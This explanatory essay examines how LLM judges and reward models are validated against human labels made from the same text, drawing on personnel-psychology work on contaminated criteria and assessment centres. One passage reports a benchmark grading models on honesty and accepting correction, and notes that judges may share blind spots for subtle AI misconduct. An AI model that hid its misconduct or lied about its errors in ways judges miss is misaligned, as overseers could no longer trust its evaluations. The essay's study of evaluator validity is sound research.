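# Validating AI evaluators against human labels made from the same information

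## What it means to validate an AI evaluator against human labels

An automated evaluator is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of other AI systems. Most are either large language model (LLM) judges or reward models. An LLM judge is prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. A reward model is trained on human preferences, typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so that it can score new answers. Both are faster and cheaper than human evaluation.

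Many decisions now depend on these scores. A filter can use a judge's scores to block some of a chatbot's replies before they reach the user. Safety testers use judges to estimate how often an attack makes a model produce harmful text, and developers compare two models by how often a judge prefers each one's answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments of judges in working evaluation pipelines. Developers also often use reward models' scores to train another model, which learns to produce whatever scores well.

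An AI evaluator's scores are useful only if they follow the quality being evaluated, such as whether an answer is correct. This is the target quality, and validity is how closely the scores follow it. Developers can seldom observe the target quality directly for thousands of outputs, so they compare the evaluator's scores with human labels. In the terms of psychological testing, the evaluator's score is the predictor and the human label is the criterion. Any match between the two is agreement. Scores can agree with labels without being valid, because a person who reads the same text as the evaluator may be misled by the same features. Personnel psychologists met a similar problem in job ratings, and they call variation in a criterion that does not come from the target quality "contamination".

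### The usual procedure

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how practitioners use LLM judges and found a common sequence. Practitioners choose the outputs and criteria, tune the model and prompt, score everything, and report how well the scores correlate with a reference measure, often a set of human labels.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out long data analyses, contains a typical example of the final check. The researchers drew 450 responses, half of which the judge had marked correct and half incorrect. Annotators read the task question, the reference answer and the model's response, then followed the same instructions as the judge to decide whether the response was correct. They did not see the judge's score or reasoning. Their decisions matched the judge's on 419 of the 450.

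Hiding the judge's score stops annotators from copying it, but doesn't correct errors in the material that they and the judge both see. If a reference answer is wrong, the annotators and the judge will both tend to mark good responses as bad. A human label made from the same material that the evaluator receives is a same-source label.

Researchers usually collect several labels per item so they can also measure how well the annotators agree with each other. They then compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement among annotators, reasoning that a judge need not match people better than they match each other.

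### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If a person and an AI evaluator each mark ten answers as pass or fail, and give the same mark to eight of them, agreement is 80 percent. The figure is easy to read, but it depends on how common each label is. Two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree, even if neither looks closely at the answers.

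Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share to expect if the two raters handed out their labels independently, each at their own usual rate. Suppose that the person and the judge each pass eight of the ten answers. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of items and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so p_e is 0.68 and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each had passed only five answers, p_e would be 0.50, and the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. For the *LongDS-Bench* audit, with its evenly balanced sample, kappa works out at about 0.86.

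Percent agreement and kappa can look very different for the same judge. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that a judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance probably explains only part of this drop. Much of it seems to come from ties, because their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. If the labels were spread evenly over "first", "second" and "tie", as they describe the benchmark, 85 percent agreement on all the items would give a kappa near 0.78. Anyone comparing two such figures needs to know whether they cover the same items.

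Correlation suits scores on a scale. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Suppose people give four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both correlations are 1, although the judge never gives the same score as the people and kappa is slightly below zero. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics side by side for this reason. The average absolute error can reveal a judge that is uniformly too strict, and kappa at the pass mark shows whether the judge and reviewers agree on the decision that matters most to a student.

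The choice changes which judges look acceptable. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 models and three expert annotators per item the same task of scoring 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Only 27 also passed a kappa-based test, which required a model to agree with the annotators at least about as well as they agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.801).

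Agreement measures, including kappa and correlation, cannot distinguish between the reasons two raters might agree. Kappa corrects only for the agreement that two unconnected raters would reach by chance. Suppose a human and an evaluator grade eight answers, four long and four short, with two correct answers in each group. If both pass every long answer and fail every short one, they agree completely, and kappa and correlation are both 1. Yet each grades only four of the eight answers correctly, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Length is a shared cue here, meaning a feature of the item that influences both the human and the evaluator.

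### A real case

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) put 24 leading models through 904 scenarios that test, for example, whether a model stays honest when honesty has drawbacks or accepts correction from the people in charge of it. An LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, graded the conversations from 1 (the model shows exactly the problem behaviour) to 5 (exemplary), and a public ranking of the models was based on these grades.

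To validate the judge, 50 people with AI expertise rated 50 selected scenarios, with five people rating each one. They were recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Each rater read the transcript in a chat window, gave a score on the judge's own 1–5 rubric, and ticked which of the listed good and bad behaviours they had seen.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge and raters' mean score, Pearson's r | 0.84 |
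| Judge and raters' mean score, Spearman's ρ | 0.75 |
| Average gap between judge and raters' mean | 0.54 points |
| Scenarios with a gap of at most one point | 84% |
| Same category (pass, borderline or fail) | 70% |
| Agreement among raters, Krippendorff's α | 0.73 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement, as kappa does, but handles more than two raters and ordered scales. Petrova and Burden concluded from these results that the judge was well calibrated with human evaluators, although the judge and raters often cited different behaviours to support similar scores.

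The correlation is high by the standards of the field, but the judge and the raters put the same conversation in different categories in three scenarios out of ten. Part of this disagreement comes from how Petrova and Burden chose the sample. They selected scenarios by the judge's own scores and took 30 of the 50 from the middle of the scale, where the raters also disagreed most among themselves. A random sample of the 904 scenarios would contain a different mix, and its correlation could be higher or lower than 0.84.

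The models ranked sixth to eighteenth score between 4.00 and 3.45, a range hardly wider than the judge's average error on a single scenario. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of scenarios, so they affect the ranking less than this comparison suggests. But errors that recur whenever a model writes in a certain style do not cancel, and they can distort the ranking. If the human raters respond to that style in the same way, the validation study will count the shared error as a success. Petrova and Burden acknowledge a related limitation, that LLM judges may share systematic blind spots, especially for subtle misconduct that the leading models also fail to recognise.

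### How common the practice is

Research on text generation has adopted LLM judges faster than it has adopted checks on them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four major conferences on language technology. By 2025, 46 percent of the papers used an LLM judge and 43 percent used human evaluation. Only 16 percent explicitly compared the two, about a third of the papers that used a judge.

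When researchers do validate, they rely heavily on this one comparison. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, July 2026) surveyed eight leading social science journals. Of 2,143 papers, 27 used an LLM to measure a social concept, in 50 separate measurement tasks. For 38 of these tasks (39 in the survey's running text), the researchers assessed convergent validity by comparing the LLM's measurements with an accepted measurement of the same concept. In 30 tasks, that accepted measurement came from people. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, and only one type of validation for 28 of the other 42.

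These papers are mostly about LLMs that label tweets, headlines or survey answers, so they bear only indirectly on LLMs that judge AI output. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends distinguishing the two uses as "LLM-as-annotator" and "LLM-as-evaluator". Validation follows the same logic in both and has the same weak point. Agreement between two measurements is good evidence when each could have been wrong independently of the other. Desai and colleagues add that comparing a new instrument only with earlier measurements can carry over their poor definitions. They also found that some of the human labels used as a standard were of doubtful quality, including one set based on a sample of 50 posts out of 68,000.

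### Facts, expert standards and opinions

Whether a shared cue spoils a validation study depends on what the evaluator has to track. This could be at least three things: a fact about the output, an expert standard, or people's opinions.

Some target qualities, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, are facts that don't depend on what readers believe. Human labels are only evidence about these facts. If a confident tone or tidy layout sways both the human and the AI judge, they will agree more often without either becoming more accurate.

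Expert standards are harder to classify. A German law examiner who grades an answer as *ausreichend* ("sufficient", the pass mark) applies a norm that exists because examiners maintain it. An AI judge may agree with the examiner because both reward a well-ordered legal argument, which is part of the standard. But they may also agree because both reward length, and that agreement is spurious, since most examiners would presumably reject length as a criterion once someone pointed it out. Medicine has many evaluations of this mixed type. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, plots 13 studies that report percentage agreement between judges and human experts and 10 that report kappa. A single agreement figure can cover very different criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which evaluates chatbot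 replies to users who show signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether a reply embellishes, to 0.97, for whether it fails to refer the user to help.

Predicting people's opinions can also be a legitimate goal for an evaluator. Whether a joke is funny, a tone is warm or a summary is pleasant to read depends on how people respond, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. If a developer wants a judge to predict which of two replies users will prefer, and users prefer longer replies, removing the influence of length on its scores would make it a worse predictor. Anyone who overrules the public's view of what is offensive or helpful by appealing to an independent standard also has to explain whose standard it is.

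The same judge can rank quite differently on the two kinds of target. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, placed fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record preference, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the target is only one possible cause of the difference. Still, this judge's agreement with preferences was a poor guide to how well it would recognise correct answers.

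### When several ratings are reasonable

The argument for opinion is stronger when an item has no single right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a careful rater could defend more than one rating, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. For example, a remark may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another, and the rating instructions may not specify which setting to assume.

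Standard validation uses forced choice, in which each rater must pick one option and the researchers combine the picks into a "gold" label. This hides cases where a rater finds more than one option reasonable. The alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, which contains every option they consider reasonable. Suppose a person and an AI judge both find "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible for some remark. Under forced choice, the person picks "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic", so the study records a disagreement even though they see the remark the same way. Forced choice can also hide a real difference. Two raters may both answer "not toxic" although one of them considers "toxic" equally reasonable, and someone designing a cautious filter would need to know that.

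LLMs vary widely in how they settle such cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, estimated how often a model that rejects an option under forced choice would still include it in a response set. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The final version covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs. In it, judges selected by the usual forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse at practical work, such as filtering outputs or estimating how common a property is, than judges selected with response sets.

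The 31 percent figure depends on modelled human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. Guerdan and colleagues varied the assumed human behaviour over the range they had estimated for the LLMs. The result shows how far wrong the usual procedure can go, but how often this happens with real raters is still unknown. Their remedies take little extra work. Researchers can add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or collect both forced choices and response sets for a small part of the sample. In their experiments, collecting both for 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

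When the target is opinion, the labels have to come from the people whose opinion matters, under conditions that resemble the ones that matter. A paid rater who skims a medical answer and a patient who acts on it may judge it differently. Many rubrics also mix questions of fact with questions of opinion. *Pressure Reveals Character*, for example, covers both whether a model lied about its own error, which is a fact, and whether it declined a request gracefully, which is closer to a matter of opinion. The same confident phrasing could mislead both the judge and the raters about the lie and legitimately improve their opinion of the refusal. Both effects would raise the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' labels.

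## Contaminated criteria in personnel selection

Employers have tested job applicants since the early twentieth century, and the psychologists who built the tests had to show that they worked. In a typical validation study, applicants take a test, the employer hires some of them, and months later supervisors rate how well the new hires do the job. If high scorers tend to get high ratings, the psychologist reports the correlation as evidence that the test is valid. The supervisors' ratings play the same role as human labels in validating an AI evaluator, and they have a similar weakness, because a supervisor can rate someone highly for reasons unrelated to the work.

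Psychologists call this the criterion problem. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, observed that psychologists saw validation almost as their profession's trademark but gave little systematic attention to constructing criteria. By then, researchers had published hundreds of studies checking tests against job criteria. According to Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, these studies began to show that researchers had taken much more care over the tests than the criteria.

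### Ultimate and actual criteria

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for everything that a selection or training programme is ultimately meant to achieve. For an office job, that would include everything that makes someone good at it. Nobody can measure all of that, so employers rely on an "actual criterion", a measure they can obtain, such as a rating form or a production record.

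Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* uses the example of an administrative assistant. The ultimate criterion is doing the job well, and the actual criterion is a manager's rating, which might cover typing, punctuality and dealings with clients. The rating is relevant because these are all part of doing the job well. Brown defines relevance as the share of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. In practice people have to judge relevance, because calculating it would require scores on the ultimate criterion.

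Deficiency is the part of the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion leaves out. In Brown's example, a manager's rating of an assistant omits filing, creativity, and written and spoken communication. Contamination is anything in the actual criterion that isn't part of the ultimate criterion. In this rating, it includes how much the manager likes the assistant and how attractive the assistant is. Brown also counts random error as contamination, so a rating can be contaminated without consistently favouring anyone.

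One criterion can have both faults. The US armed forces traditionally validated their enlistment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, against grades in military training, which came largely from written exams. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) points out that such grades may leave out crucial tasks that involve handling equipment, and may depend more on verbal ability than the job does.

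Gottfredson also distinguishes between what a criterion measures and whether the organisation should want it, and a criterion can fail on either count. For example, a typing test might measure typing accurately even though typing matters little to the success of the office.

### Brogden and Taylor's classification

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching module from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists four types of criterion bias, adapted from Brogden and Taylor:

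- Criterion deficiency: the criterion omits something that matters.
- Criterion contamination: the criterion includes something extraneous.
- Criterion scale unit bias: the steps on the scale are unequal. On a five-point form, for example, moving from 1 to 2 may take a much larger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.
- Criterion distortion: the criterion combines the right elements with the wrong weights.

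Marine Corps data in the National Research Council's volume show how much the weights can matter. Researchers compared riflemen's results on hands-on job tests with their General Technical scores, an aptitude measure that the Corps used to assign recruits to infantry jobs. The aptitude score correlated 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. Live fire was also the less repeatable test, though this explains little of the gap. The researchers gave live fire a quarter of the weight in the total score. A higher weight would have made the aptitude score look less valid, with no change in any rifleman's performance.

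### Bias that follows the predictor

Gottfredson credits Brogden and Taylor with also distinguishing criterion bias that is correlated with the predictor from bias that is not. Uncorrelated bias makes a test look less valid than it is, while correlated bias can make it look more valid.

Suppose an employer hires 80 people, 40 with high test scores and 40 with low ones. Thirty of the high scorers and ten of the low scorers turn out to be good at the job. Supervisors then rate each person as good or poor and get 16 of the 80 wrong. The table shows what happens when those 16 errors are distributed differently.

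| Supervisors' errors | High scorers rated good | Low scorers rated good | Correlation of test and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true performance) | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to the test | 26 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 0.30 |
| In line with the test | 38 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Against the test | 22 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.10 |

Half of the employees have high scores and half get good ratings, so each correlation is the difference between the two shares. In the second row, supervisors misjudge one person in five regardless of test score. In the third, they rate eight poor performers with high scores as good and eight good performers with low scores as poor. In the last row they do the reverse, perhaps because they resent new staff who seem clever. The supervisors rate 80 percent of the employees correctly in all three cases with errors, but the test's apparent validity ranges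 from 0.10 to 0.90.

The two kinds of bias also affect an employer's choice between tests differently. Errors unrelated to any of the tests shrink every correlation in the same proportion. Errors like those in the second row would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.30 and one of 0.40 to 0.24, so with a large enough sample the employer would still choose the better test. Correlated bias can change which test looks better. The National Research Council quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach's warning about criteria that raise one predictor's apparent validity while lowering another's. Training grades could do this by favouring a verbal test over a mechanical one when the job mainly requires mechanical skill.

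Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not solve the problem. Random errors tend to cancel when a supervisor rates someone repeatedly, but a supervisor who favours articulate people will probably do so each time. Brown, citing the psychologists Binning and Barrett, writes that systematic bias can persist across occasions and inflate validity coefficients.

A high correlation can therefore be a sign that the criterion is faulty. *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion* (Gulliksen, 1976) argued that test developers usually accept the available criterion as final and revise their tests to agree with it. Gulliksen described tests that had high validity coefficients when they should have had low ones, given their content and earlier data, and others with the opposite pattern. Changing the criteria had often reversed these results. He urged developers to examine the criterion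 whenever a coefficient seemed too high or too low.

Some psychologists stress the opposite error, that a low correlation with ratings may understate how well a hiring test predicts the work itself. *Selection Tests Work Better Than We Think They Do* distinguishes predicting performance from predicting performance ratings. Part of the variation in ratings comes from the raters, and a test cannot be expected to predict that part because applicants have not yet met them. This argument is sound for rating errors unrelated to the test. But the same ratings can also contain errors related to the test, and the correlation shows only the net effect of both.

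Gottfredson considers it difficult in practice to know whether a criterion has any substantial biases, let alone whether they are correlated with the predictor. This is difficult because there is no ultimate criterion. To sort the supervisors' errors as the table does, a researcher would first have to know who was really good at the job.

### Where the bias comes from

Psychologists also classify contamination by its source, because the source gives some indication of whether the bias will follow the test.

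Opportunity bias arises when people work under unequal conditions that they do not control. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, describe the problem for taxi drivers. An accident record may reflect icy roads, a careless pedestrian or a hidden defect in the car as well as the driver's skill. If drivers meet these hazards by chance, the record is merely noisy. But if the company gives the safer daytime routes to the recruits who scored highest on its hiring test, they will have fewer accidents, and the test will seem to have predicted careful driving.

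Group-characteristic bias arises when a person's criterion score depends on a group they belong to. For example, Bingham and Freyd report that supervisors tended to rate long-serving employees above newcomers. One explanation was that supervisors did not want to admit that employees had not improved after years under their direction. This bias could inflate the apparent validity of a job knowledge test, since long-serving employees have had more time to learn the answers. It would reduce the apparent validity of a test on which the favoured group scored lower.

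Bias from knowing the predictor score is the most obvious source of inflation. In an example from SIOP's module, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The score may influence the rating at least as much as the employee's actual ability does. The textbook *Applied Psychology in Talent Management* lists this bias under contamination, alongside bias due to group membership and bias in ratings.

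Contamination is direct when the rater knows all or part of the test score. Subtler contamination can occur even when the rater knows nothing about the score, because the same irrelevant belief or cue influences both the score and the rating. For instance, verbal skill could help a recruit on both a written aptitude test and written training exams without making the recruit a better mechanic.

Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, looked for several of these biases in a real validation study. They examined supervisors' ratings of new employees after one month and after five:

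- Supervisors' liking for an employee had a very large association with their ratings, independent of the employee's ability.
- Their expectations about an employee's qualifications were correlated with the ratings at one month but not at five.
- At five months, but not at one, they gave higher ratings to employees of their own ethnic group.
- There was no evidence of bias by sex.

When the researchers controlled for these possible biases statistically, their estimates of the test's validity fell substantially. This suggests that contamination had inflated the original estimates. But supervisors may like people partly because those people work well. If so, controlling for liking also removes some real information about performance, and the adjusted estimates could be too low. Controlling for ability does not fully answer this objection, because equally able people can differ in how well they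 do the job.

### The field's remedies

The oldest remedy, which Bingham and Freyd recommended in 1926, is to keep test scores from the people who give the ratings. This prevents direct contamination, but a supervisor who has never seen the scores can still share the test's bias towards articulate people. Assessment centres, where observers rate candidates on simulated job tasks, later became an important setting for examining how much this kind of shared bias inflates apparent validity.

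Researchers can also collect criteria separately from the ratings that decide pay and promotion, since supervisors and employees both have reasons to influence ratings that have consequences. Gottfredson cites a finding by the psychologist Bartlett that scores gathered for research were sometimes uncorrelated with scores gathered for appraisal on the same performance measure. The purpose of a rating can therefore change what it measures, although this does not prove that the research scores were more accurate.

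Another option is to use several criteria. Brown reports a meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues in which objective and subjective measures of performance had a corrected correlation of only 0.389, so relying on one could miss much of what the other captures. In the 1980s the US military developed at least 16 types of performance measure, including work samples, computer simulations and supervisors' ratings, as possible criteria for its enlistment standards. It treated hands-on tests as the benchmark, but even these depended on people to run and score them, and Gottfredson describes a report that military experts often coached the people they were testing. Extra criteria help most when they have different faults, so adding more supervisors' ratings helps little if the supervisors all favour confident speakers.

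Under professional guidance, researchers must defend the criterion as part of a validation study. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) is the American Psychological Association's official statement on employee selection testing. In its teaching module, SIOP asks researchers to rule out other factors that could affect the relationship between a test and its criterion, and says that several criteria are often best. In the United States, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures also set detailed requirements for showing that criteria are job-related. Brown explains that these requirements matter particularly when employers use the criteria for decisions that affect legally protected groups differently.

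### From hiring tests to AI evaluators

Most of these terms have a direct counterpart in the evaluation of AI outputs.

| Term | In hiring | With an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Test score | Score from an LLM judge or reward model |
| Ultimate criterion | Everything that makes a good employee | The target quality, such as correctness |
| Actual criterion | Supervisor's rating | Human label |
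| Relevance | Rating covers real parts of the job | Label follows the target quality |
| Deficiency | Rating omits written communication | Labeller reads a program but never runs it |
| Contamination | Manager favours attractive staff | Labeller favours long answers |
| Scale unit bias | Unequal steps on a rating form | Unequal steps on a 1–5 rubric |
| Distortion | Wrong weight on live fire | Too much weight on layout in an overall grade |
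| Opportunity bias | Some drivers get safer routes | Some models get easier questions |
| Group-characteristic bias | Supervisor favours own ethnic group | Labeller favours a familiar developer's model |
| Knowledge of the predictor | Supervisor learns the test score | Labeller sees the judge's verdict |

The analogy is weakest in that the predictor, a hiring test, and the criterion, a supervisor's rating, are based on different observations. The test records how an applicant performs in an exam room, while the supervisor sees months of work. A correlation between the score and the rating is therefore evidence that something about the person influenced both. It might be an irrelevant trait, such as charm, but an accidental feature of the test paper would not usually affect the supervisor's rating.

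An LLM judge and a human labeller usually read the same text, as they did in the *LongDS-Bench* audit, so an accidental feature of the text can influence both directly. The closest equivalent in hiring would be to validate a test by having a supervisor re-mark the same exam papers. Close agreement would show that two people can mark the papers consistently, but not that the test identifies good employees. Subtle contamination is therefore a more immediate risk for AI evaluators than for hiring tests.

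Reward models differ further from the hiring case because developers train them on human preferences. If the people who provide the training data favour confident answers, the model can learn to score those answers higher. Validation against new labels from similar people may then make this bias look like accuracy. Gulliksen's complaint about developers who revise tests to fit a faulty criterion applies even more strongly here, since the purpose of the training is to fit the labels.

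In other respects AI labels may be less contaminated than job ratings. A labeller who reads an anonymous answer once isn't swayed by friendship with its author or by a need to justify years of supervision. Researchers can also give several models identical questions, which removes one form of opportunity bias. For some target qualities, they can even observe the ultimate criterion. A developer can run a program to find out whether it works, whereas an employer can't observe everything that makes a good administrative assistant.

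## Assessment centres as a test of the contamination hypothesis

An assessment centre is a procedure for judging how well people would do a job, usually a management job. Candidates work through a series of exercises that simulate parts of the job while trained assessors observe and rate them. Employers use the ratings to hire, promote and train managers, and psychologists have argued for decades about why the ratings predict anything. One suspicion is that assessors and employers simply favour the same kind of person, which would make the centres a large-scale example of a contaminated criterion.

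### How an assessment centre works

*An Assessment Center Approach to Officer Development* (Komar and Wise, 1980) lists the in-basket and the leaderless group among common exercises. In an in-basket exercise, a candidate deals with letters and memos that might be waiting on a manager's desk. In a leaderless group, several candidates solve a problem together, and nobody is put in charge.

Russell and Kuhnert (1992) describe in *New Frontiers in Management Selection Systems* how assessors watch a candidate, decide which dimension (such as leadership or judgement) each piece of behaviour illustrates, and rate the candidate on every dimension. The assessors then usually discuss the candidate until they agree on an overall rating. Validation studies correlate this overall rating with a criterion such as promotion or a supervisor's appraisal.

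The assessors are sometimes psychologists but more often managers two or three levels above the candidates. Komar and Wise cite the usual requirements that assessors know the job, have succeeded as managers, and have skills much like the ones they will be rating. Companies also tend to choose the dimensions by interviewing their own managers. This is sensible if those managers know what good management is, but it means the company's existing preferences can enter the ratings through both the assessors and the choice of dimensions.

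### Valid or merely prescient?

Assessment centres were meant to work by measuring managerial skills. If they did, a candidate's leadership rating in one exercise should resemble their leadership rating in another, and should be less closely related to their ratings on other skills. Russell and Kuhnert found only limited support for this in the studies they reviewed. Researchers had also used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scores that could account for the many ratings. They typically found two to four such scores, although assessors often rate many more skills. The overall ratings nevertheless predicted who would rise in the company.

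In 1977 the psychologists Richard Klimoski and William Strickland suggested an explanation in a paper that asked whether assessment centres were "valid or merely prescient". Assessors may intuitively grasp what the company values when it promotes people. They could then predict whom the company will favour without necessarily predicting who will perform well.

Suppose a company tends to promote people who speak forcefully in meetings, although they run their departments no better than anyone else. The assessors are managers who rose through the same system, and they give high ratings to candidates who dominate the group discussion. Five years later, many of these candidates have been promoted. The ratings do predict promotion, and an employer can use them for that purpose. But an employer who uses them to find better managers will get the same kind as before, even though the validity coefficient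 seems to justify the choice.

This contamination is subtle. It would be direct if a supervisor read the assessment report before writing an appraisal, or if the company promoted people because the centre rated them highly.

Klimoski and Brickner set out the competing explanations in 1987. The table summarises them, with a finding that would count against each.

| Explanation | Why ratings would match later success | What would count against it |
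|---|---|---|
| Direct contamination | Managers learn the ratings and act on them | Ratings predict success when nobody at the company sees them |
| Subtle contamination | Assessors and company favour the same type of person | Ratings predict results that the company's opinion cannot influence |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Candidates who hear that they did well gain confidence and try harder | Ratings predict success when candidates get no feedback |
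| Performance consistency | People who did well in the past do well again, and assessors pick up on this | Ratings improve on a prediction from past performance |
| Managerial intelligence | Ability helps people in both the exercises and the job | Ratings predict success among equally able people |

If intelligence makes someone better at both the exercises and the job, an assessment-centre rating can be a valid predictor of job performance even though it measures something other than the dimensions on the form. Ingold's *Transparency of Assessment Centers* reports that ratings predicted job performance better when the organisers did not tell candidates which dimensions the assessors were rating. This may be because some people are good at working out what a situation demands, which would help them both in the exercises and at work.

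### Sealed scores at AT&T

The telephone company AT&T was the first in American industry to use an assessment centre, and the centre's design happened to exclude direct contamination. In 1956 AT&T began the Management Progress Study, which followed young managers through their careers. Bray (2024), who designed and directed the study, recalls in *Reminiscing in Tempo* that its first 20 years included two assessment centres and many interviews with the participants and their bosses.

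The first centre opened in St. Clair, Michigan, with a staff of eight psychologists, according to Grant (2024), one of the original assessors. The company set it up to collect data on the managers' personal characteristics, not to make decisions about them. Komar and Wise report that the psychologists assessed 274 managers, reassessed them eight years later, and did not reveal the results to management. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, which covers the study because experts also rated the men's happiness, gives a total sample of 422, with career data for 266 of them at the last follow-up. About 56 percent had reached at least the third of seven management levels, the normal level for graduates.

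The company never saw the ratings, so they could not have influenced its promotion decisions. Bray and Grant reported in *The Assessment Center in the Measurement of Potential for Business Management* (1966) that the ratings still predicted the men's advancement, and psychologists have cited the study ever since as evidence that centres work.

Sealing the scores didn't stop the psychologists and the company from having the same idea of what a successful manager looks like. The choice of assessors may have made this less likely. Grant had joined AT&T only in June 1956, and the centre was his first assignment, so he had little time to learn whom the telephone companies promoted. But he had worked in two large firms before that, and he would not have needed inside knowledge to recognise the sort of man a large American company was likely to promote in the 1950s.

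Later centres were more exposed to both kinds of contamination. Michigan Bell, one of AT&T's operating companies, opened the first centre for practical use in 1958. It used the ratings to select managers, and none of the assessors was a professional psychologist.

### What 107 correlations show

By the 1980s there were enough studies to compare centres whose results leaked with those whose results did not. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) pooled 107 validity coefficients from 50 studies. It corrected the averages for unreliable criteria and for range restriction, which lowers a correlation when a study can follow only the candidates the company selected.

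| Criterion | Coefficients | Average correlation | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings of potential | 13 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Job performance ratings | 44 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Career advancement | 33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Job ratings on the centre's own dimensions | 9 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| All | 107 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The top row fits Klimoski and Strickland's argument. A supervisor who rates potential is estimating how far someone could rise, which is close to predicting whom the company will favour. The gap between 0.53 and 0.36 is about as large in the uncorrected figures, so the corrections didn't create it. But Gaugler and colleagues point out that performance may simply be harder to predict, because it also depends on co-workers, customers and materials that a manager doesn't control.

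Career advancement gives the argument less support. If assessors were mainly good at foreseeing promotions, they should predict career advancement better than they predict performance ratings. They do before correction, with correlations of 0.30 for advancement and 0.25 for ratings, but the two correlations are equal after correction. That tie depends on how Gaugler and colleagues corrected for unreliability. They assumed that promotions and salaries were perfectly reliable measures and that the ratings had an average reliability of 0.61, so this correction raised only the correlation for ratings.

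They then tested for contamination by judging, for each of 105 coefficients, how far knowledge of the assessment results could have influenced the criterion. They saw no plausible threat for 50, a minor problem for 25 and a plausible threat for another 25. For the remaining five, they thought contamination could explain most of the result. If leaked ratings inflated validity, the coefficients with the greatest threat should have been the highest. Instead, the correlation between threat and validity was close to zero, at −0.07.

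The type of study made little difference either. The corrected average was 0.36 in pure experiments, where nobody used the ratings to make decisions. It was 0.39 in studies that gave candidates feedback and followed them over time, and 0.43 in similar studies without feedback. Gaugler and colleagues concluded that direct contamination does not explain why centres predict success.

This is good evidence that direct contamination is not the main explanation, though it could still have a small effect. With 105 coefficients, the 95 percent interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.26 to 0.12, even if all the coefficients are independent. The one exception was for ratings of potential, where validity was higher in studies that gave candidates feedback. Candidates may have told their supervisors how they had done, or good news may have changed how they behaved. Only a handful of studies used this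 criterion, so the exception may also be due to chance.

### Why the null result does not cover subtle contamination

Gaugler and colleagues in effect compared studies according to whether the person who gave the criterion rating could have known the assessment score. Knowing the score makes no difference to subtle contamination, since a supervisor who likes forceful speakers will favour them with or without the assessment report.

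The average correlation of 0.37 could come entirely from managerial skill, or skill could account for 0.20 and a shared taste for forceful speakers could add 0.17 in every study. If leaks have no effect, sealed and leaky studies would both average 0.37 in either case. Comparing them can't show which explanation is right, because the shared taste would raise the correlation equally in both groups.

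Gaugler and colleagues warned that their coefficients might reflect an idea of "a good manager" that assessors shared with the people who later rated or promoted the candidates, and that their analyses had not detected it.

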